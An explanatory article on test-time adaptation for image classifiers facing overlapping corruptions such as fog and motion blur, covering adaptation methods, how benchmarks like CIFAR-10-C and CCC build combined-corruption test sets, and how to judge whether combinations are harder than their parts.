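# Test-time adaptation when several image corruptions overlap

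## Test-time adaptation and the ways shifts can combine

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning techniques for updating a trained model after deployment, using only the unlabelled inputs it receives. Researchers have developed it mostly for image classifiers, which lose accuracy when fog, blur or sensor noise makes incoming pictures look unlike the training pictures. The standard tests give each picture one such defect, called a corruption, but a real photograph may have several at once. It is hard to find out how well adaptation handles these combinations, partly because papers use the same few terms for quite different tests and the word "fail" for different results.

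### A heron in fog

Suppose a phone has a classifier trained on sharp daylight photographs of herons, gulls and crows. The phone's owner photographs a heron on a foggy morning from a moving boat, and the picture comes out pale and smeared, unlike the training pictures. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025), a benchmark of adaptation on phones and other small devices, uses the same pair of defects, fog and motion blur, as its example of corruptions that overlap in one image.

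This kind of mismatch is called covariate shift. The distribution of images, p(x), differs between training and use, while p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the image x, stays the same. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, distinguish covariate shift from label shift, in which classes become more or less common, as they would if the owner moved to a wetland full of herons. The assumption that p(y|x) stays the same is a convenient simplification. If fog and blur are thick enough to hide the bird, little in the image determines the label, but a benchmark still scores predictions against the label of the clean original.

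One remedy is to collect foggy photographs, label them and retrain, but that takes time and people. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) set out a stricter problem, which they call fully test-time adaptation. The method has only the trained model and the unlabelled test images; it cannot use the training data or change how the model was trained. The adapted model is compared with the unadapted one, and Danilowski and colleagues write the goal as an inequality in which the adapted model must score higher on the same test data.

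### Learning without labels

A classifier computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the heron photograph gets 2 for gull, 1 for heron and 0 for crow, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier wrongly predicts gull.

Softmax entropy measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes:

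H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c.

With natural logarithms, the heron photograph has an entropy of 0.83. The lowest possible value is 0, when one class has all the probability, and the highest for three classes is ln 3, about 1.10. Entropy minimisation updates the model to lower this number. An update that raised the gull score from 2 to 4 would reduce the entropy to 0.27 and count as progress, even though the bird is a heron, because the formula doesn't use the true label. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on corrupted images from the CIFAR-100-C test set, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often. That is a tendency over many images, and the model can still be confident and wrong about a single image such as this one.

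A pseudo-label is a predicted class used as if it were the true class. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. For this photograph, the pseudo-label "gull" gives a loss of −ln 0.665, or 0.41, and reducing that loss raises the probability of gull. The true label, "heron", would give a loss of 1.41, and training on it would raise the probability of heron instead. Many methods therefore accept only confident predictions as pseudo-labels. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude this photograph, but a threshold of 0.6 would accept it and train the model towards the wrong class.

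Batch normalisation works inside the network. It rescales activations, the intermediate numbers that the layers pass along, one channel (roughly, one kind of visual feature) at a time:

x′ = γ (x − μ) / σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation (its normalisation statistics), and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. An unadapted network keeps the statistics of its training data. Suppose those are μ = 10 and σ = 2, and four foggy photographs give activations of 14, 14, 16 and 16 (a real layer also averages over positions in the image). Normalising with the stored statistics gives 2, 2, 3 and 3, well above the average of zero that clean images would give. Recomputing the statistics from the four photographs gives μ = 15 and σ = 1, so the normalised values become −1, −1, 1 and 1. With γ = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the layer then outputs −1, −1, 2 and 2.

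### Seven methods in brief

Most of the methods that recur in tests of adaptation combine these ingredients.

- Normalisation-statistics adaptation, often written BN-adapt, replaces the stored means and variances with those of the current test batch. It leaves every learned weight alone.
- Tent does the same, then takes a gradient step on γ and β to lower the average entropy of the batch. Those parameters make up less than 1% of the model, and since the prediction comes before the step, each step helps only later batches.
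- EATA, which Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, minimises entropy too but skips images whose entropy is high or whose outputs resemble those it has already used. A penalty discourages changes to parameters that matter for ordinary, uncorrupted images.
- SAR, from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, also skips high-entropy images, and it looks for parameter values around which small changes do not raise the entropy much. When the running average of the entropy becomes suspiciously small, SAR restores the original parameters.
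- SHOT, the method of *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (2020), freezes the final classifier and retrains the feature extractor beneath it. It uses pseudo-labels together with an objective that favours predictions that are confident one by one and varied as a group.
- NOTE, described in *NOTE* (2022), corrects the normalisation statistics separately for each image. It targets streams in which neighbouring images are alike, so that a batch average misrepresents the data.
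- T3A builds a prototype for each class from the features of earlier test images and gives a new image the class of the nearest prototype. It needs no gradients and does not touch the feature extractor.

T3A assigns labels using prototypes, but accounts differ on whether this changes the classifier. *TTVD* (2024) says it adjusts the classifier's linear layer, whereas *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (2022) says the classifier's parameters stay the same.

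The heron photograph would not affect all of these methods equally. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) uses a version of EATA with an entropy limit of 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes, or 0.44 for three classes. This version would skip the photograph, while Tent would learn from it. BN-adapt doesn't use predictions, so its result depends on which images share the batch, and that depends on how the corruptions combine.

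### Overlap, mixed streams and changing streams

Given 1,000 clean photographs of birds and two corruptions, fog and motion blur, we can build a test in at least three ways.

Corruptions overlap when, for example, fog is added to each of 1,000 photographs and the foggy images are then blurred, so that every image has both defects. Danilowski and colleagues represent a corruption as a function of an image, a corruption type and a severity. They represent an overlap as one such function applied to the output of another.

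A mixed stream of 1,000 photographs might have fog added to 500 and blur to the other 500, in shuffled order. A batch of 64 will hold roughly 32 of each, but no photograph will have both corruptions.

A changing stream could contain the same two sets of 500 photographs, with all the foggy ones before the blurred ones. Almost every batch would then have a single kind of corruption, and the model would have to adapt from one to the other partway through.

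Overlapping corruptions and mixed streams put different demands on a method. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls a test single-domain when all its images come from one shifted distribution, and mixed-domain when a batch can draw on several. A test of 1,000 photographs that all have the same fog and the same blur is therefore single-domain. The images are harder to recognise, but a batch average still describes one population, whereas in a mixed stream it can combine several. Suppose two foggy images give activations of 14 and 16 in some channel, and two blurred ones give 4 and 6. The shared mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 5.1, so the normalised values are about 0.8 and 1.2 for fog, and −1.2 and −0.8 for blur. The sign of the value passed to the next layer then shows which corruption an image has, but little about what the image depicts.

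The field's terminology obscures this distinction. The SAR paper uses "mixed distribution shifts" for mixed streams, while *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) uses "mixed corruptions" for several corruptions in a single image. *Covariance-aware Feature Alignment* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and Kumagai, 2022) uses "multiple" for a collection in which some images are foggy and others blurry. "Compound" is also ambiguous, since *Test-time Adaptation in the Dynamic World with Compound Domain Knowledge Management* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses "compound domain" for the various conditions, such as changes of weather or location, that a model encounters over time. The abstract of *MoETTA* describes test samples "affected by diverse and potentially conflicting domain factors", which sounds like overlap, but the formal definition shows otherwise. It is usually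 quicker to look up how a test set was made than to interpret its name.

A single dataset can also combine overlapping corruptions, mixed batches and a change over time. For example, the first 500 photographs could be a shuffled mix, half with fog alone and half with fog and blur, while the remaining 500 all have both blur and sensor noise. Maharana and colleagues point out that the settings in their survey are not mutually exclusive and probably occur together in deployment. The CCC (Continuously Changing Corruptions) benchmark already combines overlap with change over time, using pairs of corruptions whose strengths drift gradually over a long stream. Attributing a poor score on such data to overlap requires a comparison that holds the order and length of the stream fixed.

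### What "adaptation fails" can mean

Three claims go under this name. The adapted model may be less accurate on overlapping corruptions than on single ones. Its gain over the unadapted model may be smaller. Or the adapted model may be worse than the unadapted one, in which case the owner of the phone would have done better to leave it alone. Some invented accuracies, in per cent, show how these come apart:

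| Test | Unadapted model | Adapted model | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single corruptions | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Overlap, case A | 30 | 55 | +25 |
| Overlap, case B | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Overlap, case C | 50 | 45 | −5 |

The adapted model falls short of 80% in every overlap case. In case A, however, adaptation contributes more than it did on single corruptions, and the whole decline comes from the difficulty of the images. Case B has a smaller gain but still a useful one. Only in case C does adaptation do damage. The arithmetic behind the table is short:

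change in adapted accuracy = change in unadapted accuracy + change in gain.

For case A this gives −25 = −30 + 5, and for case C it gives −35 = −10 − 25. The left-hand side alone doesn't determine the two terms on the right.

Case A occurs in practice. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a standard test set with one corruption per image at five severities. From the mildest severity to the strongest, Tent's average accuracy fell from 90.87% to 81.42%. The unadapted model's fell much further, from 86.90% to 56.49%, so Tent's gain rose from about 4 points to about 25. Tent reduced accuracy in 6 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, mostly mild ones on which the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. At the lowest severity of the brightness corruption, for example, it lowered accuracy by 1.14 points. Because the harm occurred mostly where accuracy was high,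 a low score alone doesn't show that Tent did harm. These results don't show how overlapping corruptions behave, since each image had only one.

Adaptation can do much more harm than that, again without any overlap. When Wang and colleagues tested a model trained on MNIST's handwritten digits on photographs of house numbers, the unadapted model got 71.3% wrong and Tent raised the error to 79.8%. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that Tent improved accuracy on all 15 standard corruptions in ordinary tests. Under the strongest temporal correlation tested, with images ordered so that neighbouring ones were alike, Tent improved accuracy on none of the corruptions, and accuracy fell by 12.65%.

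The effect on adaptation's gain is easier to infer from accuracy when the stream is mixed. An unadapted model with stored statistics processes each image separately, so shuffling the images does not change its average accuracy. Fan and colleagues cite a strong method whose accuracy drops from 71.3% to 65.9% when the corruptions are mixed. If both tests use the same images, the gain over the unadapted model also shrinks by 5.4 points, though this does not show that the adapted model is less accurate than the unadapted one. The same inference fails when corruptions overlap, because the images themselves change and the unadapted model loses accuracy too.

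Danilowski and colleagues conclude that all the adaptation algorithms they tested fail when several shifts overlap in one image. They support this with the accuracy of SHOT, the best of them, which fell steeply from 79.9% on single corruptions to 39.1% on three at once. But by their own inequality, an algorithm fails if it doesn't beat the unadapted model on the same images, and these two figures don't show how accurate that model was. If the unadapted model scored 15% on the triply corrupted images, SHOT more than doubled its accuracy, whereas if it scored 45%, SHOT made it worse.

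## Building test images with several corruptions

No standard download includes the triply corrupted images on which SHOT scored 39.1%. CIFAR-10-C applies only one corruption to each image, so Danilowski and colleagues had to make their own. Anyone else who wants to combine corruptions, such as fog and motion blur, has to do the same, choosing the corruptions, their strengths and their order. These choices can considerably change the accuracy of the unadapted model.

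### One corruption at a time

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each type is a function with five severity levels, which makes 75 conditions. They also provide smaller datasets, including CIFAR-10-C, which uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. These images are 32 by 32 pixels and split evenly among ten classes.

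| Family | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

*CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the download page, describes a separate file for each corruption type. The first 10,000 images in each file are the test set at severity 1, and the last 10,000 are the test set at severity 5. All the types share one label file. Each type therefore has 50,000 images, and the 15 types have 750,000 in total. The seventh image in the fog file shows the same object as the seventh in the motion-blur file, which makes it easy to compare a model's predictions on one picture under two corruptions. However, combining the two files cannot produce a picture with both corruptions. Averaging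 the foggy and blurred versions, for example, would give a double exposure with half the fog.

Each corruption type has a list of parameter settings, numbered by severity. Higher severities replace more pixels with random ones for impulse noise and widen the filter for Gaussian blur. The severities are not matched in difficulty across types. The unadapted ResNet-26 (a small convolutional network) that Danilowski and colleagues used correctly classified 60.55% of CIFAR-10-C's foggy images at severity 5, but only 26.89% of those with Gaussian noise. To account for such differences when scoring a model, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its errors over the five severities of a type and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, on the same images. This adjusts the scores but not the images, so the amount of damage from "two corruptions at severity 5" still depends on which two are used.

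Strictly speaking, ImageNet-C already contains overlapping corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, and they point out that an image with Gaussian noise therefore has slight compression damage too. Results on thumbnails also may not carry over to photographs of ordinary size. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the paper that the 2019 one supersedes, reports that tests on corrupted 32-by-32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones. Those tests compared unadapted networks on single corruptions, but stacking corruptions seems unlikely to make results at the two sizes agree.

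The benchmark comes with four extra corruption types for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate, which changes how colourful an image is. With these included, the data loader in the Python package detectors lists 19 CIFAR-10-C corruptions. The four extra types form six pairs, or twelve if order counts, which can be used to choose a learning rate or a threshold without using the test pairs.

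In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) extended the benchmark with two sets of new single corruptions, CIFAR-10-C-bar and ImageNet-C-bar. They were worried that models did well on the original 15 types because their training images had undergone similar changes. In one experiment, training on shifted and superimposed copies of images helped with motion blur, although no training image had actual motion blur. To find unfamiliar corruptions, they measured how much each corruption changes the activations in a network's last hidden layer, averaged over many images, and picked new ones whose effects were far from those of the originals. The new sets do not test combinations, but the measure might help design sets that do, for example by showing whether fog followed by blur changes the activations in a new way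 or merely resembles thicker fog.

### Starting again from the clean images

In the notation of Danilowski and colleagues, χ(x, τ, μ) is the image x after corruption τ at severity μ. A photograph with fog at severity 3 and then motion blur at severity 2 is

x′ = χ(χ(x, fog, 3), motion blur, 2).

A third corruption wraps the whole expression once more. The innermost x is the clean photograph.

Downloading the CIFAR-10-C fog file and blurring its images saves a step and may be good enough for a quick look. But it limits the test to the five stored strengths of fog, and fog can only be the first corruption. The stored pixels have also lost information. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and an 8-bit file has 256 levels for them. Values above 1 are clipped to 1, and all others are rounded to the nearest level.

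Clipping can erase the contrast between an object and its background. Suppose the white feathers of a gull have the value 0.7 against a cloud of 0.9, and a brightness corruption adds 0.3 to both. The values become 1.0 and 1.2, and clipping reduces the second to 1.0. If the next corruption halves every value, the feathers and the cloud both end up at 0.5, and the gull is no longer visible. Without clipping, they would be 0.5 and 0.6.

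Rounding to 8 bits usually matters less. Neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, far less than the spread of noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Rounding becomes noticeable after a heavy loss of contrast. If contrast falls to a tenth, a patch of plumage that spans 52 levels is reduced to about six, and no later step can recover the lost detail. ImageNet-C's stored files are also compressed, so blurring a stored noisy image also blurs the compression artefacts.

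Generating from clean images doesn't solve this automatically. If each corruption function clips and rounds its own output, a chain of two functions loses the same information as the shortcut. One option is to keep full decimal values between the steps, then clip and round once at the end. Another is to clip only where a camera would. Fog and motion blur both affect light before the sensor records it, so clipping between them is unrealistic. A sensor does cut off very bright values before the phone's software compresses the file, so clipping between motion blur and compression is realistic. Either choice seems defensible as long as single-corruption and overlapping images get the same treatment.

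Hendrycks and Dietterich gave every image its own fog cloud, because real fog varies even when its thickness doesn't. But if the foggy version of a photograph has a different cloud from the foggy, blurred version, part of any difference in accuracy comes from the clouds. To avoid this, one can store a random seed for each photograph and reuse it to make all five versions (clean, fog, blur, fog then blur, blur then fog). The cloud is then the same wherever fog occurs, so differences in accuracy can be attributed to the corruptions and their order.

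### Noise before blur, or after it

Take noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, independent from pixel to pixel, and a blur that replaces each pixel with the mean of the 3×3 block around it. If the noise comes first, the blur averages nine independent noise values in every block. The standard deviation of such an average is smaller by a factor of √9:

0.10 / √9 ≈ 0.033.

If the blur comes first, nothing averages the noise afterwards, and its standard deviation stays at 0.10. The two images have the same corruptions with the same settings, yet one has three times as much noise as the other. Apart from clipping, the bird itself looks identical in both. Writing B for the blur, x for the image and n for the noise, the results are

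noise then blur: B(x + n) = B(x) + B(n)

blur then noise: B(x) + n.

The noise also differs in texture. The 3×3 blocks around two neighbouring pixels share six of their nine values, so after the blur the noise at those pixels has a correlation of 2/3. Blurred noise looks like soft blotches rather than the fine grain of unblurred noise. A classifier that relies on fine texture could easily respond differently to the two.

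Order can matter even when each corruption treats every pixel separately. Suppose a heron is 0.30 darker than the water behind it, the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.10, and fog halves all contrasts. Without fog, the difference is three times the noise. If the noise is added after the fog, the heron differs from the water by 0.15 and the noise is still 0.10, so the ratio falls to 1.5. If the noise is added first, the fog halves both the difference and the noise, and the ratio is still 3.

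Corruptions in an ordinary photograph have a natural order. Fog and snow are in the scene, motion blur builds up while the shutter is open, noise arises in the sensor, and JPEG compression comes last. But some phones smooth a noisy picture after taking it, which amounts to adding blur after noise, so that order is also plausible.

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, describe a subtler problem with shrinking and blurring an image, which is that the order determines what scene the image represents. If the blur comes first, the result depicts a fuzzy object, perhaps one with damaged edges. If the shrinking comes first, it depicts a sharp object that has moved further away from someone with poor eyesight. They excluded scaling from their test for this reason.

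### How many tests there are

Fifteen corruption types give 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs, or 210 if order counts. Each corruption in a pair can have any of five severities, so each ordered pair has 25 severity combinations, for a total of 210 × 25 = 5,250 conditions. Applying these to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would produce 52.5 million images. At 3,072 bytes each (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), they would take up about 161 gigabytes uncompressed, compared with 2.3 gigabytes for the 15 single corruptions at all five severities. Ordered triples would need 2,730 × 125 = 341,250 conditions and 3.4 billion images.

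Those numbers fit on a disk more easily than into a schedule, since each adaptation method has to run on every condition, preferably several times. Some of the pairs would also tell us little about overlap. If an image gets Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.10 twice, independently, the result is Gaussian noise of

√(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14.

Combining Gaussian noise with shot noise should come close to applying one corruption at a higher strength, so any extra loss of accuracy on that pair probably reflects strength more than combination. Of the 105 pairs, 21 lie within one family and 84 combine two families. Family is an imperfect guide to similarity, since fog and snow are both weather corruptions but look very different. Still, a test set drawn mostly from the 84 is more likely to contain effects that no single corruption produces.

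Every published test set is therefore a selection from this space. Danilowski and colleagues picked combinations they thought plausible, CCC uses strengths that keep accuracy steady, and Mason and colleagues sampled systematically from a small set of corruption types.

### Combinations chosen by hand

Danilowski and colleagues worked on CIFAR-10 images because overlaps need corruption functions in code. Their other dataset, PACS, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches from different sources, and no function turns one into another. They chose five pairs that may occur together in practice and applied both members at severity 5:

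- snow with motion blur
- snow with defocus blur
- fog with impulse noise
- zoom blur with Gaussian noise
- brightness with zoom blur

They also chose five triples, again at severity 5, but name only one (frost, fog and snow). The method adapts on a set of images that all have the same combination and is evaluated on a larger set with that combination.

The five pairs are a reasonable selection for realism, but a small one, at just under 5% of the 105 possible pairs. Four of them include a blur, snow and zoom blur appear twice each, and seven of the 15 corruption types do not appear at all. The list also omits fog with motion blur, the combination that Danilowski and colleagues use to motivate their work. They do not give the order in which the corruptions were applied. Read from left to right, each pair follows the order in a camera, from scene to lens to sensor, but it would help to know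 for certain, because zoom blur applied after Gaussian noise would smooth much of the noise away.

The bigger difficulty is that overall strength grows with the number of corruptions. A triple at severity 5 adds two more corruptions to a single one at the same severity. Comparing singles with triples therefore mixes the effects of at least three things: the number of corruptions, their types, and how much of the image survives. To isolate the effect of number, one would have to test each member of a triple on its own, then weaken the combination until the unadapted model performed about as well on it as on the singles.

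### Pairs of matched difficulty

CCC controls difficulty directly. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) designed it as a long stream in which the corruption keeps changing while the images stay about equally hard. If difficulty varied, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the images had become harder. They built the stream from ImageNet's validation images in four steps.

1. They interpolated the parameters of the 15 corruptions, so that severity runs from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. If severity 2 stood for noise of 0.06 and severity 3 for noise of 0.08, then 2.25 would stand for 0.065. That gives 21 strengths, counting 0, at which the corruption is absent.
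2. They measured the difficulty of every setting. A setting consists of a first corruption with its severity and a second corruption with its severity, applied in that order. For each one they corrupted the same 5,000 images and recorded the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet.
3. They chose a target accuracy of 34%, 17% or 2% (CCC-Easy, CCC-Medium and CCC-Hard) and looked for a path from one corruption to another. A path starts with the first corruption alone. Each move lowers the severity of the first by 0.25 or raises that of the second by 0.25, and the path ends when the first is gone.
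4. At each point on the path they drew 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, depending on how fast the stream should change, cropped and flipped them at random, and applied the two corruptions. The next path then leads from the second corruption to a third.

The measurements in step 2 were a large job. There are 210 ordered pairs and 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of severity for each, so the number of calibration images is

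210 × 441 × 5,000 = 463,050,000,

which agrees with the "more than 463 million" that Press and colleagues report. In 41 of the 441 combinations at least one severity is 0. That leaves 400 per pair, or 84,000 settings in all, in which two corruptions really do overlap.

Each run has 7.5 million images, and each difficulty has nine runs, with three random orders of corruptions at each of three speeds. Since ImageNet has 50,000 validation images, each photograph appears about 150 times in a run, with a different crop and usually a different corruption. On CCC-Medium, a path has 33.9 points on average. At 2,000 images per point, a path lasts about 68,000 images, so a run contains about 110 paths.

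The algorithm in the appendix chooses the path whose average accuracy is closest to the target, so individual points on the path can be easier or harder. On CCC-Hard, every path has 41 points. That is only possible if it starts with one corruption alone at severity 5, takes 20 steps lowering that corruption and 20 raising the other, and ends with the other alone at severity 5. The same ResNet-50 averages 18.0% on ImageNet-C's single corruptions at severity 5, so the ends of these paths should typically be much easier than the 2% target. The difficulty is also specific to that network. An unadapted vision transformer, which has a different architecture, gets 42.0% on CCC-Medium, where the ResNet-50 gets 17.3%.

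CCC does not usefully control for order. Its calibration covers both orders of each pair, but the stream always applies the fading corruption first and the growing one second. On a path from Gaussian noise to motion blur, which Press and colleagues illustrate, the blur smooths the noise. On the reverse path, sharp noise lies on top of a blurred picture. Matching the accuracy compensates for some of this by changing the severities, but the noise in the two streams will still differ in texture. Press and colleagues also did not select pairs for plausibility, since they drew the next corruption at random. In their example of a transition from zoom blur to snow, crisp snowflakes fall in front of an already blurred scene.

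CCC chooses corruption strengths that keep accuracy near a target, so it can't show that two corruptions are harder for an unadapted model than one. It is better suited to studying adaptation when difficulty stays roughly level. To isolate the effect of overlap, it would need a comparison stream of single corruptions with the same accuracy, speed and length. CCC's finely spaced severity levels would make this stream fairly easy to build, at least for the Easy and Medium targets. For CCC-Hard, many single corruptions would be too easy even at severity 5.

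### Up to six at once

Mason and colleagues trained networks on clean images and on six single corruptions, then tested them on combinations to see whether training on each corruption separately was enough. Their test did not involve adaptation, but it has the most systematic treatment of the number and order of corruptions.

The six corruptions are lower contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inversion (as in a photographic negative), rotation by 90 degrees, and swirl. Mason and colleagues wanted a mix of corruption types. Inversion acts on each pixel separately, whereas undoing a rotation requires a view of the whole image. Inversion also loses no information, while impulse noise destroys some. They kept each corruption at one severity because varying the severity would have multiplied the number of tests.

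Even so, there are 1,950 ordered combinations of two to six corruptions. Mason and colleagues included every unordered set and sampled the orders:

| Corruptions per image | Sets | Possible orders in all | Orders sampled per set | Tests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 120 | 2 | 40 |
| 4 | 15 | 360 | 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 6 | 720 | 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 1 | 720 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 57 | 1,950 | | 160 |

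Without the sampling, combinations of five and six would make up almost three quarters of the tests and dominate any average. The scheme also includes all six corruptions equally often at each combination size. Impulse noise, for instance, occurs in 10 of the 30 pairs, as does every other type. This is a clear advantage over a hand-picked list, where one harsh corruption may appear in most of the triples. The number of corruptions is still linked to the damage, though, because larger combinations are more likely to include any given corruption. Impulse noise is in a third of the pairs, half of the triples and all of the sixes.

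Some of the 160 tests are duplicates. Inverting an image's colors and rotating it 90 degrees gives the same result in either order, so the two tests for that pair are identical. For other pairs, such as noise and blur, the order changes the resulting image.

The set is of limited use for outdoor photographs. Only contrast and impulse noise belong to the standard 15 types. Gaussian blur is one of the four extras, and cameras rarely produce swirling or color inversion. A study of adaptation could keep the sampling scheme but substitute corruptions such as fog, motion blur and sensor noise. Six standard types at one severity would give 160 conditions, or 1.6 million CIFAR images, which is manageable. It might be wise to stop at three corruptions, since Mason and colleagues mention that accuracy on larger combinations was often so low that trends were hard to make out.

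### Whether the heron is still there

None of these recipes has people identify what the corrupted images show, although scoring always uses the label of the clean original. This is harmless with one mild corruption. But Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities of a single corruption type as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", and a combination at severity 5 applies two or three corruptions to one image, each at its highest setting. In a CIFAR image, where a bird may be 15 pixels across, that could leave very little of the bird visible.

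Hendrycks and Dietterich write that snow, blur, pixelation and even new combinations of these do not confuse people. They offer this as motivation and did not test it on overlapping corruptions, but it is plausible for photographs of normal size when the corruptions are moderate. Rotation raises a different problem for the handwritten characters that Mason and colleagues tested alongside CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces. A handwritten N turned by 90 degrees looks very much like a Z, so a person might see the image clearly and still give an answer that doesn't match its label.

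A low score from one network isn't evidence that the corruptions have destroyed an image's content. On CCC-Hard, the ResNet-50 classifies only 1.5% of the images correctly, but the unadapted vision transformer gets 22.0%, which is 220 times the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Many of the images therefore contain enough to identify the object. How many of the others do is unknown, and a better network could only raise the lower bound on the total.

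A corrupted image can be recognisable without being realistic. The standard fog function lays a synthetic cloud pattern over the picture without accounting for distance. In real fog, the reeds beside the boat stay fairly clear while the far bank vanishes. Press and colleagues also tested on ImageNet-3DCC, which has 12 corruption types that account for the scene's geometry. Combining fog and motion blur in that way should produce images closer to the heron photograph, since nearby objects also smear more than distant ones when the boat moves sideways.

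A human check would take little work compared with 463 million calibration images. One could show people 200 images from each condition in mixed order, without showing anyone the same photograph twice, and ask them to choose among the ten CIFAR classes. If they named 95% of the single-corruption images correctly but only 60% of those with three corruptions, much of a classifier's fall from 80% to 40% would be on images that people can't recognize either. If they still named 90% of the three-corruption images correctly, the same fall would mostly reflect a weakness of the classifier, and there would be lost accuracy for adaptation to recover.

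## Measuring the loss before adaptation

Before trying any adaptation method, it makes sense to run the new images through the unadapted model, because its accuracy is the baseline that every method has to beat. This also helps show whether fog and blur together are harder than we would expect from the effect of each alone. For that comparison, we need the model's accuracy on four versions of the same photographs (clean, fog, blur, and both), with the same severities throughout, and a rule for predicting the accuracy on both from the other three.

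### A reference for pairs

One reasonable rule is that each corruption keeps a fixed fraction of the model's above-chance accuracy, whether or not the other corruption is present. The predicted accuracy on the pair is then

chance + (A − chance) × (B − chance) / (clean − chance),

where A and B are the accuracies on the two single corruptions.

In an invented example, a model sorts images into ten equally common classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The model scores 95% on clean images, 60% under corruption A and 70% under corruption B. Its clean accuracy is 85 points above chance. A leaves 50 of those points (58.8%), and B leaves 60 (70.6%). Together they should leave 0.588 × 0.706 = 41.5% of the 85 points, or 35.3 points, so the predicted accuracy is about 45%. For a third corruption, we would multiply by a third fraction.

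Subtracting chance makes little difference here (without it, the prediction is 44%), but it matters for harsh corruptions. If A and B each reduced accuracy to 20%, the uncorrected rule would predict 4%, which is worse than guessing, while the corrected rule would predict 11%.

If the model scores 30% on the pair, it is 20 points above chance. B then leaves only 20 of the 50 points that A left, or 40%, compared with 70.6% on clean images, so the combination is harder than predicted. If the model scores 55%, B leaves 45 of the 50 points, or 90%, and the combination is easier than predicted, even though the model does worse on it than on either corruption alone. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 45% is about half a point, so sampling noise could not explain either difference from the prediction.

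Accuracy on a pair of corruptions can be low even if the two don't interact. If a model scored 95% on clean images, 60% on fog and 27% on Gaussian noise, the reference accuracy for the pair would be about 20%.

### Why the reference is a convention

Other rules are just as easy to write down, and they give very different predictions for the same invented model:

| Rule | Predicted accuracy on the pair |
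|---|---:|
| Only the harsher corruption counts | 60% |
| Each keeps a fixed fraction of above-chance accuracy | 45% |
| The losses in percentage points add up | 35% |
| Each multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed factor | 16% |

A measured 40% would be worse than two of these rules predict and better than the other two, so calling a combination of corruptions "harder than its parts predict" is meaningless without specifying the rule.

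If the model either recognises a photograph or guesses, the fixed-fraction rule holds when surviving A and surviving B are independent among the photographs that the model recognises when clean. They probably aren't independent, since a small, dim gull is likely to be vulnerable to both. If every photograph that survives A also survives B, the model scores 60% on the pair. If no photograph is lost to both, it scores 35%. In both cases, a photograph survives the pair exactly when it survives each corruption separately, so the corruptions don't interact within any single image.

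The two invented results therefore support different conclusions. A score of 55% could simply reflect photographs that are hard under any corruption. A score of 30% is below the whole range, so the model must get some photographs right under A alone and under B alone but wrong under both together. Likewise, a score above 60% would mean that the model gets some photographs wrong under A alone but right once B is added. Because every version contains the same photographs, one can count both kinds directly, and these counts seem more informative than the reference.

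The rule can fail even when the same corruption is applied twice. If the model scores 60% on colour-inverted images, the reference predicts 39% after two inversions. But the second inversion restores the original image, so the model scores 95%.

Related corruptions cause a milder version of this problem. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) call two corruptions overlapping when networks that are robust to one tend to be robust to the other. They don't mean that both are in the same image. This correlation suggests a shared weakness, so it is doubtful that the two corruptions affect accuracy independently. But because it is measured across networks, it can't be used to predict how accurate one network will be on images with both corruptions.

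### How a second corruption can hurt or help

A network may be able to recognise a heron by its plumage texture or its outline. Noise obscures the texture but leaves the long neck visible, while an elastic transformation bends the neck but preserves much of the texture. Either corruption alone leaves the network a usable cue, but the two together may leave very little.

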